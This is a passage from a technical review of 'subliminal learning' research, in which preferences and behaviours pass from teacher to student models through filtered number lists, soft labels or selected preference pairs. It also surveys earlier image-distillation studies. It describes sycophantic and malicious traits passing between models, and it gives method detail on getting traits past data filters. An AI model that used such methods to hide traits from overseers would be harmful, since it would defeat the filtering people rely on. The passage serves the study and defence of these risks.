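Transfer dropped sharply but stayed above the control level. When the same teacher taught the larger Pythia-410M, transfer almost disappeared. Tests with favourite trees and colours gave similar results, although an initially weak preference for pines kept most of its strength.

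Much of the transfer in these runs therefore came from direct training on the animal's name, as in the missing-digit experiment. Tang and colleagues cannot rule out that the rest came from other words with similar meanings. Some spellings of the name also stayed in the loss, such as "bears" without a leading space, which was not on the list because it takes two tokens.

### When neighbouring tokens carry the name

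In Madl's masked-entity test, the teacher was a copy of Pythia-410M fine-tuned to favour a single brand name. The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on random tokens, with the brand name excluded from the loss for both models, so only the probabilities of the remaining words were compared. The student's probability of giving the name after neutral prompts still rose roughly 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40 over ten brands and five random seeds. Individual results ranged from 0.09 to 0.75. In free generation, the student named the brand every time, while the base model never did.

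As with entangled tokens, the explanation involves the model's output vectors. Take an invented case with three number words and only two dimensions:

| Word | Output vector | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| seven | (1, 0) | No |
| eight | (0.6, 0.8) | Yes |
| nine | (0.6, −0.8) | Yes |

A word's logit is the inner product of the activation with the word's output vector. Suppose the teacher's logits for "eight" and "nine" are each 3 higher than the student's. If the output vectors stay fixed, the student can match both only by shifting its activation by (5, 0). This raises the logits for "eight" and "nine" by 3 and the logit for "seven" by 5. "Seven" rises the most, even though it is outside the loss, because its vector lies between those of the two words the student trained on.

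Madl found this pattern in the real model. With "seven" masked, the words that rose most included "eight", "nine" and "six". Removing such neighbours from the loss as well reduced the masked word's final probability, while removing equally common random tokens had no effect:

| Further tokens removed from the loss | Nearest neighbours | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
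| 20 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

These figures come from a single run, but other tests support them. Madl edited the students' output vectors for the brand names to make them perpendicular to those of the names' neighbours. The probability of the names fell from 0.40 to at most 0.0003, while a similar edit using random directions changed nothing. In another test, Madl used no teacher with a trait and just trained a student to give the masked word's neighbours more probability. This raised the probability of the masked word itself from about 0.00007 to as much as 0.13.

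The disposition can still transfer through hard labels. Students that received only the teacher's top choice, again with the favoured word masked, reached 0.51, compared with 0.55 for soft labels. When the favoured word is masked, the teacher's next choice is often one of that word's neighbours, so a filter would have to remove the neighbours too.

This result applies only when the name is a single token. If it takes several, only the first part transfers and the student does not learn to complete the name. Many of the neighbours are also related in meaning, so the training signal was partly related to the trait. In a version closer to the number-sequence experiment, Madl gave the teacher a favourite number and masked it. The student's probability for that number reached only 0.017, though that was about 110 times the starting value. Madl does not claim that neighbouring tokens carry most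 of the signal in such experiments, and earlier tests with entangled tokens suggest that they do not.

Neighbours also matter much less for at least one more complex behaviour. Madl trained a Gemma teacher to agree with users' false claims, then distilled a student with words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" removed from the loss. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, and removing the neighbours of those words lowered this only to 59%. However, the training prompts contained claims for the model to agree with, so the student was trained in the situation that triggers the behaviour.

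### Why a small change can do without the tested output

In the number-sequence experiment with sampled tokens, the filter removes "owl" and neighbours such as "eagle" equally thoroughly. The only neighbours that can remain are numbers whose output vectors happen to lie close to the one for "owl". Apart from these, the student can learn only from small shifts in the probabilities of numbers.

This can be enough because the student has little to learn. If the prompt about owls acts mainly as one vector, that vector changes both the numbers in a list and the animal named in an answer. A student that moves towards the vector to predict the numbers better also becomes more likely to name the owl. The loss doesn't have to include the animal's name if the numbers give the student enough information about the vector.

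A student that must learn a whole function cannot use this shortcut. That may be why Dubiński and colleagues' student learned nothing about the small random network from sampled tokens, since no base model could have learned that network's outputs beforehand.

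## Must teacher and student share a base model, and what else does transfer depend on?

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference rarely transferred through number sequences unless teacher and student shared a base model, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Blank and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models represent concepts internally, so that one model learns little from the traces a steering vector leaves in another model's numbers.

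Other evidence is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues tried to transfer a skill, counting how often a letter occurs in a text, to a student built on a different base model, Nemotron. The student scored 9.5% and its control 9.3%, although training the same model directly on the task raised its score to 80.9%. However, Feng and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues saw some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models.

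Models from different developers usually differ in their initial weights, training text, size and architecture, so if a trait fails to transfer between two of them, the failure alone doesn't show which difference caused it.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang and colleagues used families of small models that vary in one respect at a time. Some Pythia-160M models started pretraining from the same random weights but received the training text in different orders. Versions of OLMo-1B were trained on different collections of text. The researchers also paired Pythia-160M with the larger Pythia-410M, and Pythia with OLMo.

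Three published Pythia models supposedly differed from the original in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues compared the earliest saved versions and found that the weights differed at step 0 but were identical to the original's by step 1, apparently because the developers had reset them. Tang and colleagues therefore had to pretrain two models with new initial weights, along with a fresh copy of the original for comparison.

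The copy had the same initial weights, data order and nominal training settings as the original, but a preference transferred between the two only about as well as between models trained on the data in different orders. Small numerical differences had built up over 143,000 training steps. For full-strength transfer, the student evidently needs the teacher's actual pretrained weights, not weights reproduced by repeating the same training.

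This agrees with the first-order argument, in which the teacher and student begin their separate training from the same weights, θ₀. For fine-tuned language models, θ₀ is the weights at the end of pretraining. Two models that started from the same random weights but were pretrained separately no longer share θ₀, so the argument neither guarantees transfer between them nor rules it out.

### How many students beat every control

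For each pair of base models, about ten teachers with the same favourite animal each wrote number lists. Tang and colleagues trained students on these lists, using 30 to 56 combinations of settings such as the learning rate. For each combination, they also trained a control student on numbers from the teacher's untuned base model. They then measured the probability that each student would complete sentences like "My favorite animal is the" with the teacher's animal.

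Many of the settings work badly, so an average over all of them could hide real transfer in a few. Tang and colleagues instead counted the students whose probability exceeded the highest reached by any control student of the same pair. With 30 controls, roughly 3% of students would do so by chance. To see how large this share could get by chance, they picked a random run in each group to serve as the control, recounted, and repeated this 20,000 times. In 95% of these reshuffles, the share stayed below a limit that ranged from 2% to 6%, depending on the row of the table.

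The gains below are in percentage points over the matching control student, and they cover only the students that passed the bar.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
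| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M to or from Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M to or from OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, the real share was larger than in any of the 20,000 reshuffles. Some transfer therefore occurs without shared initial weights, data order, text, size or architecture, but it is usually slight. When both initial weights and data order differed, four students in five failed to beat the best control, and half of those that succeeded gained less than a percentage point. Results also varied more for single animals than in the pooled rows. Among Pythia models that shared only their data order, the lion preference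 passed the bar in 98 of 1,800 runs, a rate that chance could explain.

Sharing initial weights increased transfer in Pythia. For the dog preference, it raised the average gain by about 7 points over pairs that differed in both respects, while using the same finished model raised it by about 45 points. In OLMo, sharing initial weights made no detectable difference.

Transfer between separately trained models is hard to explain if a preference reaches the numbers only through accidental connections, because those connections should differ between models. Pretraining on similar text may give models some of the same links between animals and numbers. Tang and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they found that the effect develops during pretraining. Teachers made from early checkpoints of Pythia-160M learned their favourite animal almost perfectly, yet students made from the same checkpoints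 picked up little of the preference. Transfer rose sharply only later in pretraining, at a point that varied from model to model.

The size of these effects may not carry over to other settings. Most of the experiments used models with 160 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and all the traits were simple preferences. The animals were ones every tested model already tended to name. Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after long training, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. A weaker effect was detectable much earlier. In OLMo-1B, the training did little harm to text prediction.

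Long training also narrows the gap in the table. In the Pythia models, transfer between a teacher and student with the same base model peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the data and then declined, while average transfer between different base models was still rising after 20 passes. Even so, when students from different base models trained on identical lists, the student that shared the teacher's base was ahead at every measured point in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons.

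### Some models teach well and learn badly

Swapping the teacher and student can greatly change how strongly a trait transfers. Three Pythia models with their own initial weights and data orders all passed the dog preference to the original Pythia-160M more strongly than to one another. One of these retrained models passed it readily to two closely related models but acquired little from either. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on the C4 text collection was a comparatively good teacher, and the one trained on Dolma was a comparatively good student. How well a model works in each role depends partly on the trait, since the differences were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs.

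To separate the two abilities, Tang and colleagues combined versions of a model saved at different stages of its pretraining. They made a teacher from each of 13 versions and tried it on students from all 13, which gives a 13-by-13 grid. A simple product described the results well:

transfer from version t to version s ≈ aₜ · bₛ

Here aₜ is how well version t teaches and bₛ is how well version s learns. Across thirteen such grids, their product accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation, and a correction for versions close together in training raised this to between 95% and 98%. A weak result within one model can therefore mean that the model teaches badly, learns badly or both. For example, the version of Pythia-160M saved after 85,000 steps was a better teacher than student, and later versions learned more from its numbers than it did.

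Negative results between two large models need the same caution. If the researchers tried only one direction, the other might have worked.

### Soft labels cross between models more easily

Tang and colleagues also ran their soft-label experiment with 30 pairings of different base models, using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, an OLMo model, and two generations of Qwen. In 26 pairings, the student's probability of naming the bear rose by an average of at least 2 percentage points over the controls, with a 95% interval above zero. The other four all paired a Pythia-160M student with a teacher of at least a billion parameters. As a teacher, Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters.

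A shared base gave no consistent advantage here. In 13 of the 30 pairings, the student gained more than it did from a teacher made from its own base model. In five of those 13, the more effective teacher had the weaker preference for bears.

These results challenge the original finding less than they appear to, because the loss included the word "bear" itself. When the animal names were left out, almost nothing transferred from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

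The method also needs compatible vocabularies, because the loss compares the two models' probabilities token by token. Tang and colleagues chose models with largely matching vocabularies and left the unmatched tokens out of the loss.

### Why ordinary text is a weaker test

Two other groups (Draganov et al. and Aden-Ali et al.) reported in 2026 that preferences can pass between model families through filtered answers to ordinary instructions or selected preference data. Ordinary text can carry meaning that any competent model can learn from, so a student may not need the connections peculiar to its teacher.

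In Draganov and colleagues' experiment, as Feng and colleagues describe it, a teacher told to love Catholicism answered everyday requests, and a language model removed every answer that seemed to hint at the subject. Feng and colleagues searched the remaining answers for words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found a word on their list in about one answer in 200. A different judge model, given a sample of the remaining answers, rejected about half of those with such words and 2% of the others. Feng and colleagues then generated new answers and filtered them with this stricter judge. Students trained on the new answers named Catholicism about half as often, in a single run of the smallest LoRA setting. Subtle hints that the first filter missed probably explain part of the original effect.

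Aden-Ali and colleagues' method involves no generated text. It begins with an existing collection in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. A model scores every pair with and without an instruction s, such as "You really love owls":

w = [log P(preferred | prompt, s) − log P(rejected | prompt, s)] − [log P(preferred | prompt) − log P(rejected | prompt)]

A pair scores high if the instruction makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A student then trains on the highest-scoring pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

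Hu and colleagues used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs in this way, once with an instruction to flatter the user and once with an instruction to be malicious. Training on the chosen pairs produced more of the intended behaviour than training on a random selection, both in the model that had scored the pairs and in four unrelated models. A slightly flattering answer is still flattery whichever model reads it, so this result is little evidence of whether number sequences can also transfer traits between model families.

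### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

A shared base model does not guarantee transfer. The LessWrong post *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes the effect as very brittle, because changing any one of many variables can remove it. Nief and colleagues called the effect an artifact of LoRA.

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α / r) · B A

Training updates only B and A. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how many independent directions the change can have. The constant α scales the change. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students at ranks up to 512 and found that transfer was weak at low ranks, rose, and fell again at high ones. Cats transferred best at rank 8 and eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. A preference for dolphins never transferred. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, transferred none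 of these preferences. If this pattern were general, transfer would depend on a narrow choice of training method.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, July 2026) replied that the inverted U came from using the same learning rate at every rank. When α equals r, as it did in these experiments, lower ranks need larger learning rates. Feng reproduced Nief and colleagues' curve at their learning rate of 0.0002. With the best learning rate for each rank, the left half of the U disappeared and the preference transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks.

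Transfer at higher ranks and under full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. Feng and colleagues, who extended the work in November, found that with 10,000 number lists, only lower-rank students acquired the preference for cats. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3%. With 500,000, transfer was strong at every rank they tried and under full fine-tuning. Transferring a preference for dogs under full fine-tuning required a million lists.

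Extra passes through the same lists did not make up for having fewer lists. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, high-rank students still fell short of students that had made two passes through 25,800. The students given 40 passes had memorised their lists within the first few. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with a large update can fit a small dataset by memorising its details, whereas a constrained student does better by learning what the lists have in common, which is the teacher's preference.

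To test this, they constrained high-rank students in another way, by penalising large weights in B and A. At rank 128 and with 10,000 lists, the penalised student named cats in 78% of its answers, while the student without the penalty never did. The penalised student's update lay almost entirely along a single direction, which fits the account that the student mainly has to learn one vector.

Traits that need more than one direction behave differently. In the digit classifier with three auxiliary outputs, accuracy rose with the student's rank up to about 16 and then levelled off. Feng and colleagues also repeated a test by Dubiński and colleagues in which a student learns from soft labels to answer in French when a prompt contains a woman's name. That rule transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and not at all under full fine-tuning. Each of these language-model tests used a single teacher, so we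 can't tell from them how the best rank depends on the complexity of the trait.

Careful tuning also changes which preferences seem able to transfer. Preferences for rabbits and frogs had failed in Blank and colleagues' experiments, with both steering vectors and number training. At rank 1 and with a suitable learning rate, Feng and colleagues got strong transfer for both animals, though in only one run each. They also got it for kangaroos, which had failed to transfer in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. The leopard preference still didn't transfer reliably. A preference that fails under some training settings may succeed under others, which weakens the case that the steering vector predicts what can transfer.

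The choice of learning rate weakens this reply to Nief and colleagues. Feng and colleagues chose the rate that produced the most transfer, whereas someone training a model for ordinary purposes would choose the one that gives the best predictions on new data. When Feng and colleagues used that criterion, cats and dolphins still transferred best at low ranks, but owls and dogs transferred little at any rank. The experiments refute the claim that transfer needs a special rank, but they don't show that transfer would be common in normal training.

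In July, Feng reported that with preference data, owl mentions in stories became more frequent as rank increased, the reverse of the result for numbers. In November, after testing more datasets, Feng and colleagues found instead that transfer fell or stayed roughly flat as rank increased, and that low ranks did better than full fine-tuning wherever the preference transferred.

### The disagreement over optimizers

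An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam and its variant AdamW also divide each weight's change by the recent size of its gradients, so a few very large gradients can't dominate the update.

Blank and colleagues found no transfer with SGD and concluded that an adaptive optimizer such as Adam is necessary. They traced the failure to a small fraction of the LoRA weights whose gradients are so large that they drown out the weak, consistent push towards the teacher's vector. Other groups have since obtained transfer with SGD:

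| Work | How the teacher got its trait | LoRA with SGD | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Prompt | No transfer | No transfer |
| Nief and colleagues | Prompt | About as good as AdamW | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | Transfer | Transfer with Adam |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | At least as good as AdamW | Transfer with SGD, none with AdamW |
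| Feng and colleagues | Prompt | Transfer with 100,000 lists, none with 10,000 repeated | Transfer with AdamW and at least 500,000 lists |

The learning rate explains much of the disagreement. In Tang and colleagues' LoRA students, the best rate for SGD was several hundred times the best rate for AdamW, so a researcher who tried SGD at rates suited to AdamW would barely change the model. The large gradients that Blank and colleagues found may be a real obstacle, but a high enough learning rate, sometimes with more data, overcomes it.

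Tang and colleagues' result for full fine-tuning is the opposite of what Blank and colleagues' account would predict. They trained all the weights of Pythia-160M on 10,000 lists for 20 passes and tried a range of learning rates for each optimizer. SGD transferred preferences for dogs and lions, though more weakly than LoRA did, and AdamW transferred neither. At one learning rate, AdamW damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text at least as much as SGD did, so it had not simply changed the model too little. The students that acquired a preference also became considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, and they worsened more than their control students did.

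With a steered teacher, 10,000 lists are enough to transfer the trait through full fine-tuning with Adam. Feng and colleagues repeated Morgulis and Hewitt's experiment and found about the same transfer at every LoRA rank, but somewhat less with full fine-tuning for owls and cats. How the teacher is given the trait evidently affects how much data a student needs, so results from steered, prompted and fine-tuned teachers are not interchangeable.

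### The prompt around the numbers

Qwen models have a default system prompt: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." In number-sequence experiments, researchers usually keep this prompt both when training the student and when questioning it. Nief and colleagues changed the prompt between training and questioning. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

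| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The ChatGPT prompt is the same text with different model and company names. Students trained with the Qwen prompt scored between 10% and 14% on the empty prompt at every rank from 2 to 256, even at ranks where they showed no wolf preference under their own prompt. The 12.9% therefore probably reflects how the model answers without a prompt, with little or no contribution from the teacher.

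To locate the acquired preference more precisely, Nief and colleagues switched on the trained LoRA changes only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, and most of the preference remained. When they switched the changes on everywhere except that word, the preference largely disappeared. The student had learned to associate it with "Qwen", which came before every list of numbers in its training data. Students trained with an empty prompt associated the preference with the markers that separate conversation turns, and it vanished without those markers.

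At least in Qwen, the number-trained student may express its new preference only when the conversation opens as its training examples did. This seriously limits what the student acquires, whereas a classifier copied by data-free distillation works on any picture, regardless of what came before it.

This dependence is not universal, however. Tang and colleagues' models had no chat training, system prompt or turn markers, and their students still completed ordinary sentences with the teacher's animal. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that a preference acquired from numbers can also affect pictures. When a number-trained student interpreted the text prompts for an image generator, the generator drew the student's favourite animal more often than when the original model interpreted them.

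### When the signal is there but the student misses it

Llama models usually acquire little from the standard procedure, even when teacher and student are both Llama. One explanation would be that a Llama teacher's numbers contain no usable trace of its preference. Hu and colleagues tested this by trying to recover the teacher's prompt from the numbers:

1. Put 128 trainable vectors in place of the system prompt, freeze the model's weights, and adjust the vectors until the number lists become as probable as possible.
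2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. Build up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that make the lists most probable when they serve as the system prompt.

On four sets of lists from Qwen teachers, 18 of 20 attempts produced a prompt that named the right animal. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The method also worked on lists from Llama teachers whose students had learned almost nothing, so the information was in the data, but ordinary training had failed to use it.

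Hu and colleagues reasoned that a student might do better if training resembled learning a new system prompt. They tried adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's prompt in training and testing, and separately tried training only the vectors that represent the input tokens. Each change produced transfer in the Llama models. This fits Nief and colleagues' finding that students attach the preference to tokens that appear in every example, since both changes make such tokens easier to use.

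The distinction between absent and unused information also matters for transfer between different models. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama students named cats in a few percent of theirs, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had one run. The Llama baseline was the untrained model, so number training in general may account for some of the small increase. Two further runs with 200,000 lists showed the same gap.

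A shared base model therefore greatly helps transfer through numbers, but it is not strictly required. An effect as weak as the one in Llama could easily have gone undetected in the earliest experiments, which used only about 10,000 lists.

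## Which earlier findings pointed towards the transfer of specific dispositions?

Before July 2025, most distillation research scored students on accuracy. Several groups also checked what else had passed from teacher to student, and found weaknesses, biases and tendencies that nobody had set out to copy. Nearly all of this work used image classifiers, and teacher and student rarely shared any weights.

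### Inherited weaknesses and biases

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest set of tests. Each test compared a distilled student, which learned from the correct answers and the teacher's soft labels, with an independent student, which learned from the correct answers alone. If the distilled student resembles the teacher more, the soft labels are the likely reason.

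They first looked at adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They altered 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, to make the teacher misclassify them. This worked for roughly 85% of the photographs, and they tested both students on those. The table gives the percentage that each student also misclassified.

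| Teacher and student | Independent student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 44.2 | 52.0 |
| VGG19 to VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 |
| VGG19 to ResNet-18 | 36.2 | 43.0 |
| ViT to ResNet-18 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| VGG19 to VGG11, with images made to fool an unrelated ResNet-18 | 69.0 | 70.5 |

In the first three rows, the images fooled the distilled student 7 or 8 percentage points more often than the independent student. In the last row, images made against an unrelated network fooled both students about equally often. The distilled student had therefore acquired some of its own teacher's weaknesses, rather than simply becoming easier to fool. In a further test, this happened even with distilled students that were no more accurate than the independent one.

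The effect disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the student was a convolutional network. Two other distillation methods, which match internal activations instead of outputs, raised the rate only to about 23.4%. A low weight on the soft labels does not explain the failure, since the VGG19-to-ResNet-18 student had an even lower weight.

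Ojha and colleagues also trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours. It gave the same answer to a photograph and its recoloured version 92.5% of the time. The students were not trained on recoloured photographs. The independent student was consistent 71.3% of the time and the distilled student 82.1%. A student of an otherwise similar teacher without the colour training reached only 74.0%, so about 8 of the 11 points gained came from the first teacher's colour training. The second teacher's student is equivalent to a control student in the number-sequence experiment.

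Most convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. They tend to classify a cat-shaped object with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Ojha and colleagues used a teacher trained on images in the style of paintings. This teacher relied on shape in 81% of such decisions, compared with 21% for the independent student. Distillation on ordinary photographs raised the student's share to 26% or 50%, depending on the weight of the soft labels. In the 50% case, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%.

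A social bias also transferred. The teacher learned to classify faces by gender from data that contained no faces from one racial group, and it performed relatively poorly on that group. The student's own data included the group, and an independent student trained on that data was about equally accurate across racial groups. Distillation made the student more accurate overall, but improved its accuracy less on the group that the teacher had never seen.

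### How soft labels reveal answers to unseen images

A student can learn how its teacher treats recoloured photographs without seeing any. Ojha and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier. In this invented version, each image has two features, shape s and colour c. The teacher ignores colour and computes the score z = 2s, where a positive score means "cat".

| Training image | Shape s | Colour c | Teacher's score | Hard label |
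|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 2 | Cat |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 | Cat |
| Third | −1 | −1 | −2 | Not cat |

A student trained on the hard labels could go entirely by colour, with z = c, and get all three images right. A student trained on the scores has to find weights and a constant that satisfy

w₁s + w₂c + b = z

for all three images. The only solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0 and b = 0, which is the teacher's own rule. Now take a cat in an unusual colour, with s = 1 and c = −1. The second student scores it 2, as the teacher does, while the student that goes by colour scores it −1. The second student has inherited the teacher's indifference to colour from images in which shape and colour always agreed.

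With m features, m + 1 suitable images are enough to determine a linear student completely. Deep networks have too many weights for this guarantee, but a distilled student can still resemble its teacher on kinds of images it was not trained on. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on plain grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, then distilled a student on the grey digits only. The student classified 91.8% of the coloured digits correctly, compared with 72.9% for an independent student. The regions that student and teacher assigned to each class also overlapped more on coloured digits, with a score of 0.67 compared with 0.42 for the independent student.

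As in the missing-digit experiment, all these students had trained on the same class outputs that the experimenters later tested.

### Robustness and inductive biases

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that students can inherit robustness, which makes them harder to fool. Classifiers become more robust if their training includes adversarial examples. Goldblum and colleagues distilled robust teachers into students using only ordinary images and soft labels, without the correct answers. They then attacked the students directly. The table gives the percentage of images each network still classified correctly under attack.

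| Teacher | Student | Images | Teacher under attack | Student under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| Robust WideResNet | MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 45.8 | 5.5 |
| Robust WideResNet | MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | 28.4 | 1.3 |

The students of the robust ResNet-18 kept most of its robustness without training on adversarial examples, and giving the student a different architecture lowered its robustness by only two points. But very little robustness transferred from the WideResNet, even though it was slightly more robust than the ResNet-18. Its CIFAR-10 student classified 92.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with the teacher's 84.4%, so it was evidently not a close copy.

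Robustness was also easy to lose. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the correct answers a weight of 5% in the loss on CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 25.5% to 75.9%, but its accuracy under attack fell to 0.02%.

In *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) asked whether a teacher's inductive biases show up in its soft labels and pass to a student with a different architecture. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Their question now looks similar to the question of whether a teacher's preference for owls can pass to a student through number sequences.

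Abnar and colleagues' main task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". An LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward, got 97.7% right. A transformer that could look back at all the earlier words got 96.4%. Transformers distilled from another transformer got 96.3%, while those distilled from the LSTM got 97.2%. The LSTM's students also became more like it in their internal activations and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy, although they had trained only on its outputs. Abnar and colleagues found similar effects when they distilled a convolutional network into a simpler network without built-in assumptions about images.

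These gains came from soft labels, but hard labels can have a similar effect. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) reports that a transformer trained on a convolutional network's top choices reached 83.0% on ImageNet, compared with 81.8% for one trained on its soft labels, and suggests that the student had inherited the teacher's inductive bias. *ConViT* (2021) supports this with internal measurements of such a student, whose processing had become more local, like a convolutional network's.

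Ojha and colleagues found that convolutional teachers influenced transformer students, but transformer teachers had almost no influence on convolutional students. This may be because a convolutional student's built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, are harder to override. Abnar and colleagues likewise got their clearest results when the teacher had the stronger inductive bias.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

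In all the experiments so far, the training images belonged to the task and had sensible labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained networks on labels that looked wrong to any human observer:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a target class, such as "cat", either at random or by a fixed rule.
2. Alter the image very slightly, until a trained classifier calls it a cat.
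3. Label the altered image "cat". A person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these images and labels alone, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

With random targets, the new classifier got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, and with the fixed rule it got 43.7%. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the accuracies were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule. The fixed-rule results are more surprising, because under that rule everything a person can see in the training images points consistently to the wrong class.

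Ilyas and colleagues concluded that ordinary images contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to predict the class. People don't notice these patterns, and small alterations can reverse them. The first classifier relies on them, the alterations insert them, and the new classifier learns them. The method worked across architectures, and those that learned best from the altered images were also most often fooled by adversarial examples made against the first classifier. This fits the later finding about inherited blind spots.

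"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also showed that robustness can be passed on through a dataset. The researchers replaced each training image with an unrelated image, which they adjusted until a robust classifier's last hidden layer responded to it in nearly the same way as to the original. Networks given ordinary training on the adjusted images became fairly robust. When an ordinary classifier guided the adjustment, the new networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. Robustness had therefore passed from the classifier that guided the adjustment to networks that never received its outputs as soft labels.

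Part of the main result may have a simpler cause. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) calculated that faint but visible cues in the altered images could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random targets. These cues leave most of the accuracy unexplained, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that networks can learn well from images that appear mislabelled.

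### Wallace's two experiments

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, Wallace (2019) argued that their result was a form of distillation and that the alterations were unnecessary. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it still made many mistakes; its test accuracy was 63.1%. Wallace then ran it on the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, unaltered and labelled with its wrong predictions. A new ResNet-18 with its own random starting weights, trained only on these images, reached 49.7% test accuracy.

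*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation. A half-trained classifier may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new classifier trained on that mistake learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. Wallace's filter removed every correct answer but left the rule that had produced both them and the mistakes. The format filter in the number-sequence experiment has a similar limitation.

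For the second experiment, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits to 99.1% accuracy and ran it on the pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. Wallace labeled each picture with only the network's top choice of digit, so a dress might be labeled an 8. A new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. When Wallace rescaled the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of MNIST, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

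Of the image experiments, Wallace's comes closest to the number-sequence result. The inputs have nothing to do with digits, the student gets a single hard label for each, and the labels look like nonsense. But the student learned a whole task and was tested on the same ten outputs it had trained on. The labels were also the teacher's top choices, not random samples.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the word "distillation" only in a limited sense. Their experiments worked across architectures, so the new network must have learned to use the same image features as the old one, rather than recovering its weights. They also pointed out that training on labels that agree with a classifier does not always copy it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, had constructed adversarial examples that fooled one classifier but taught a new one nothing useful about ordinary images.

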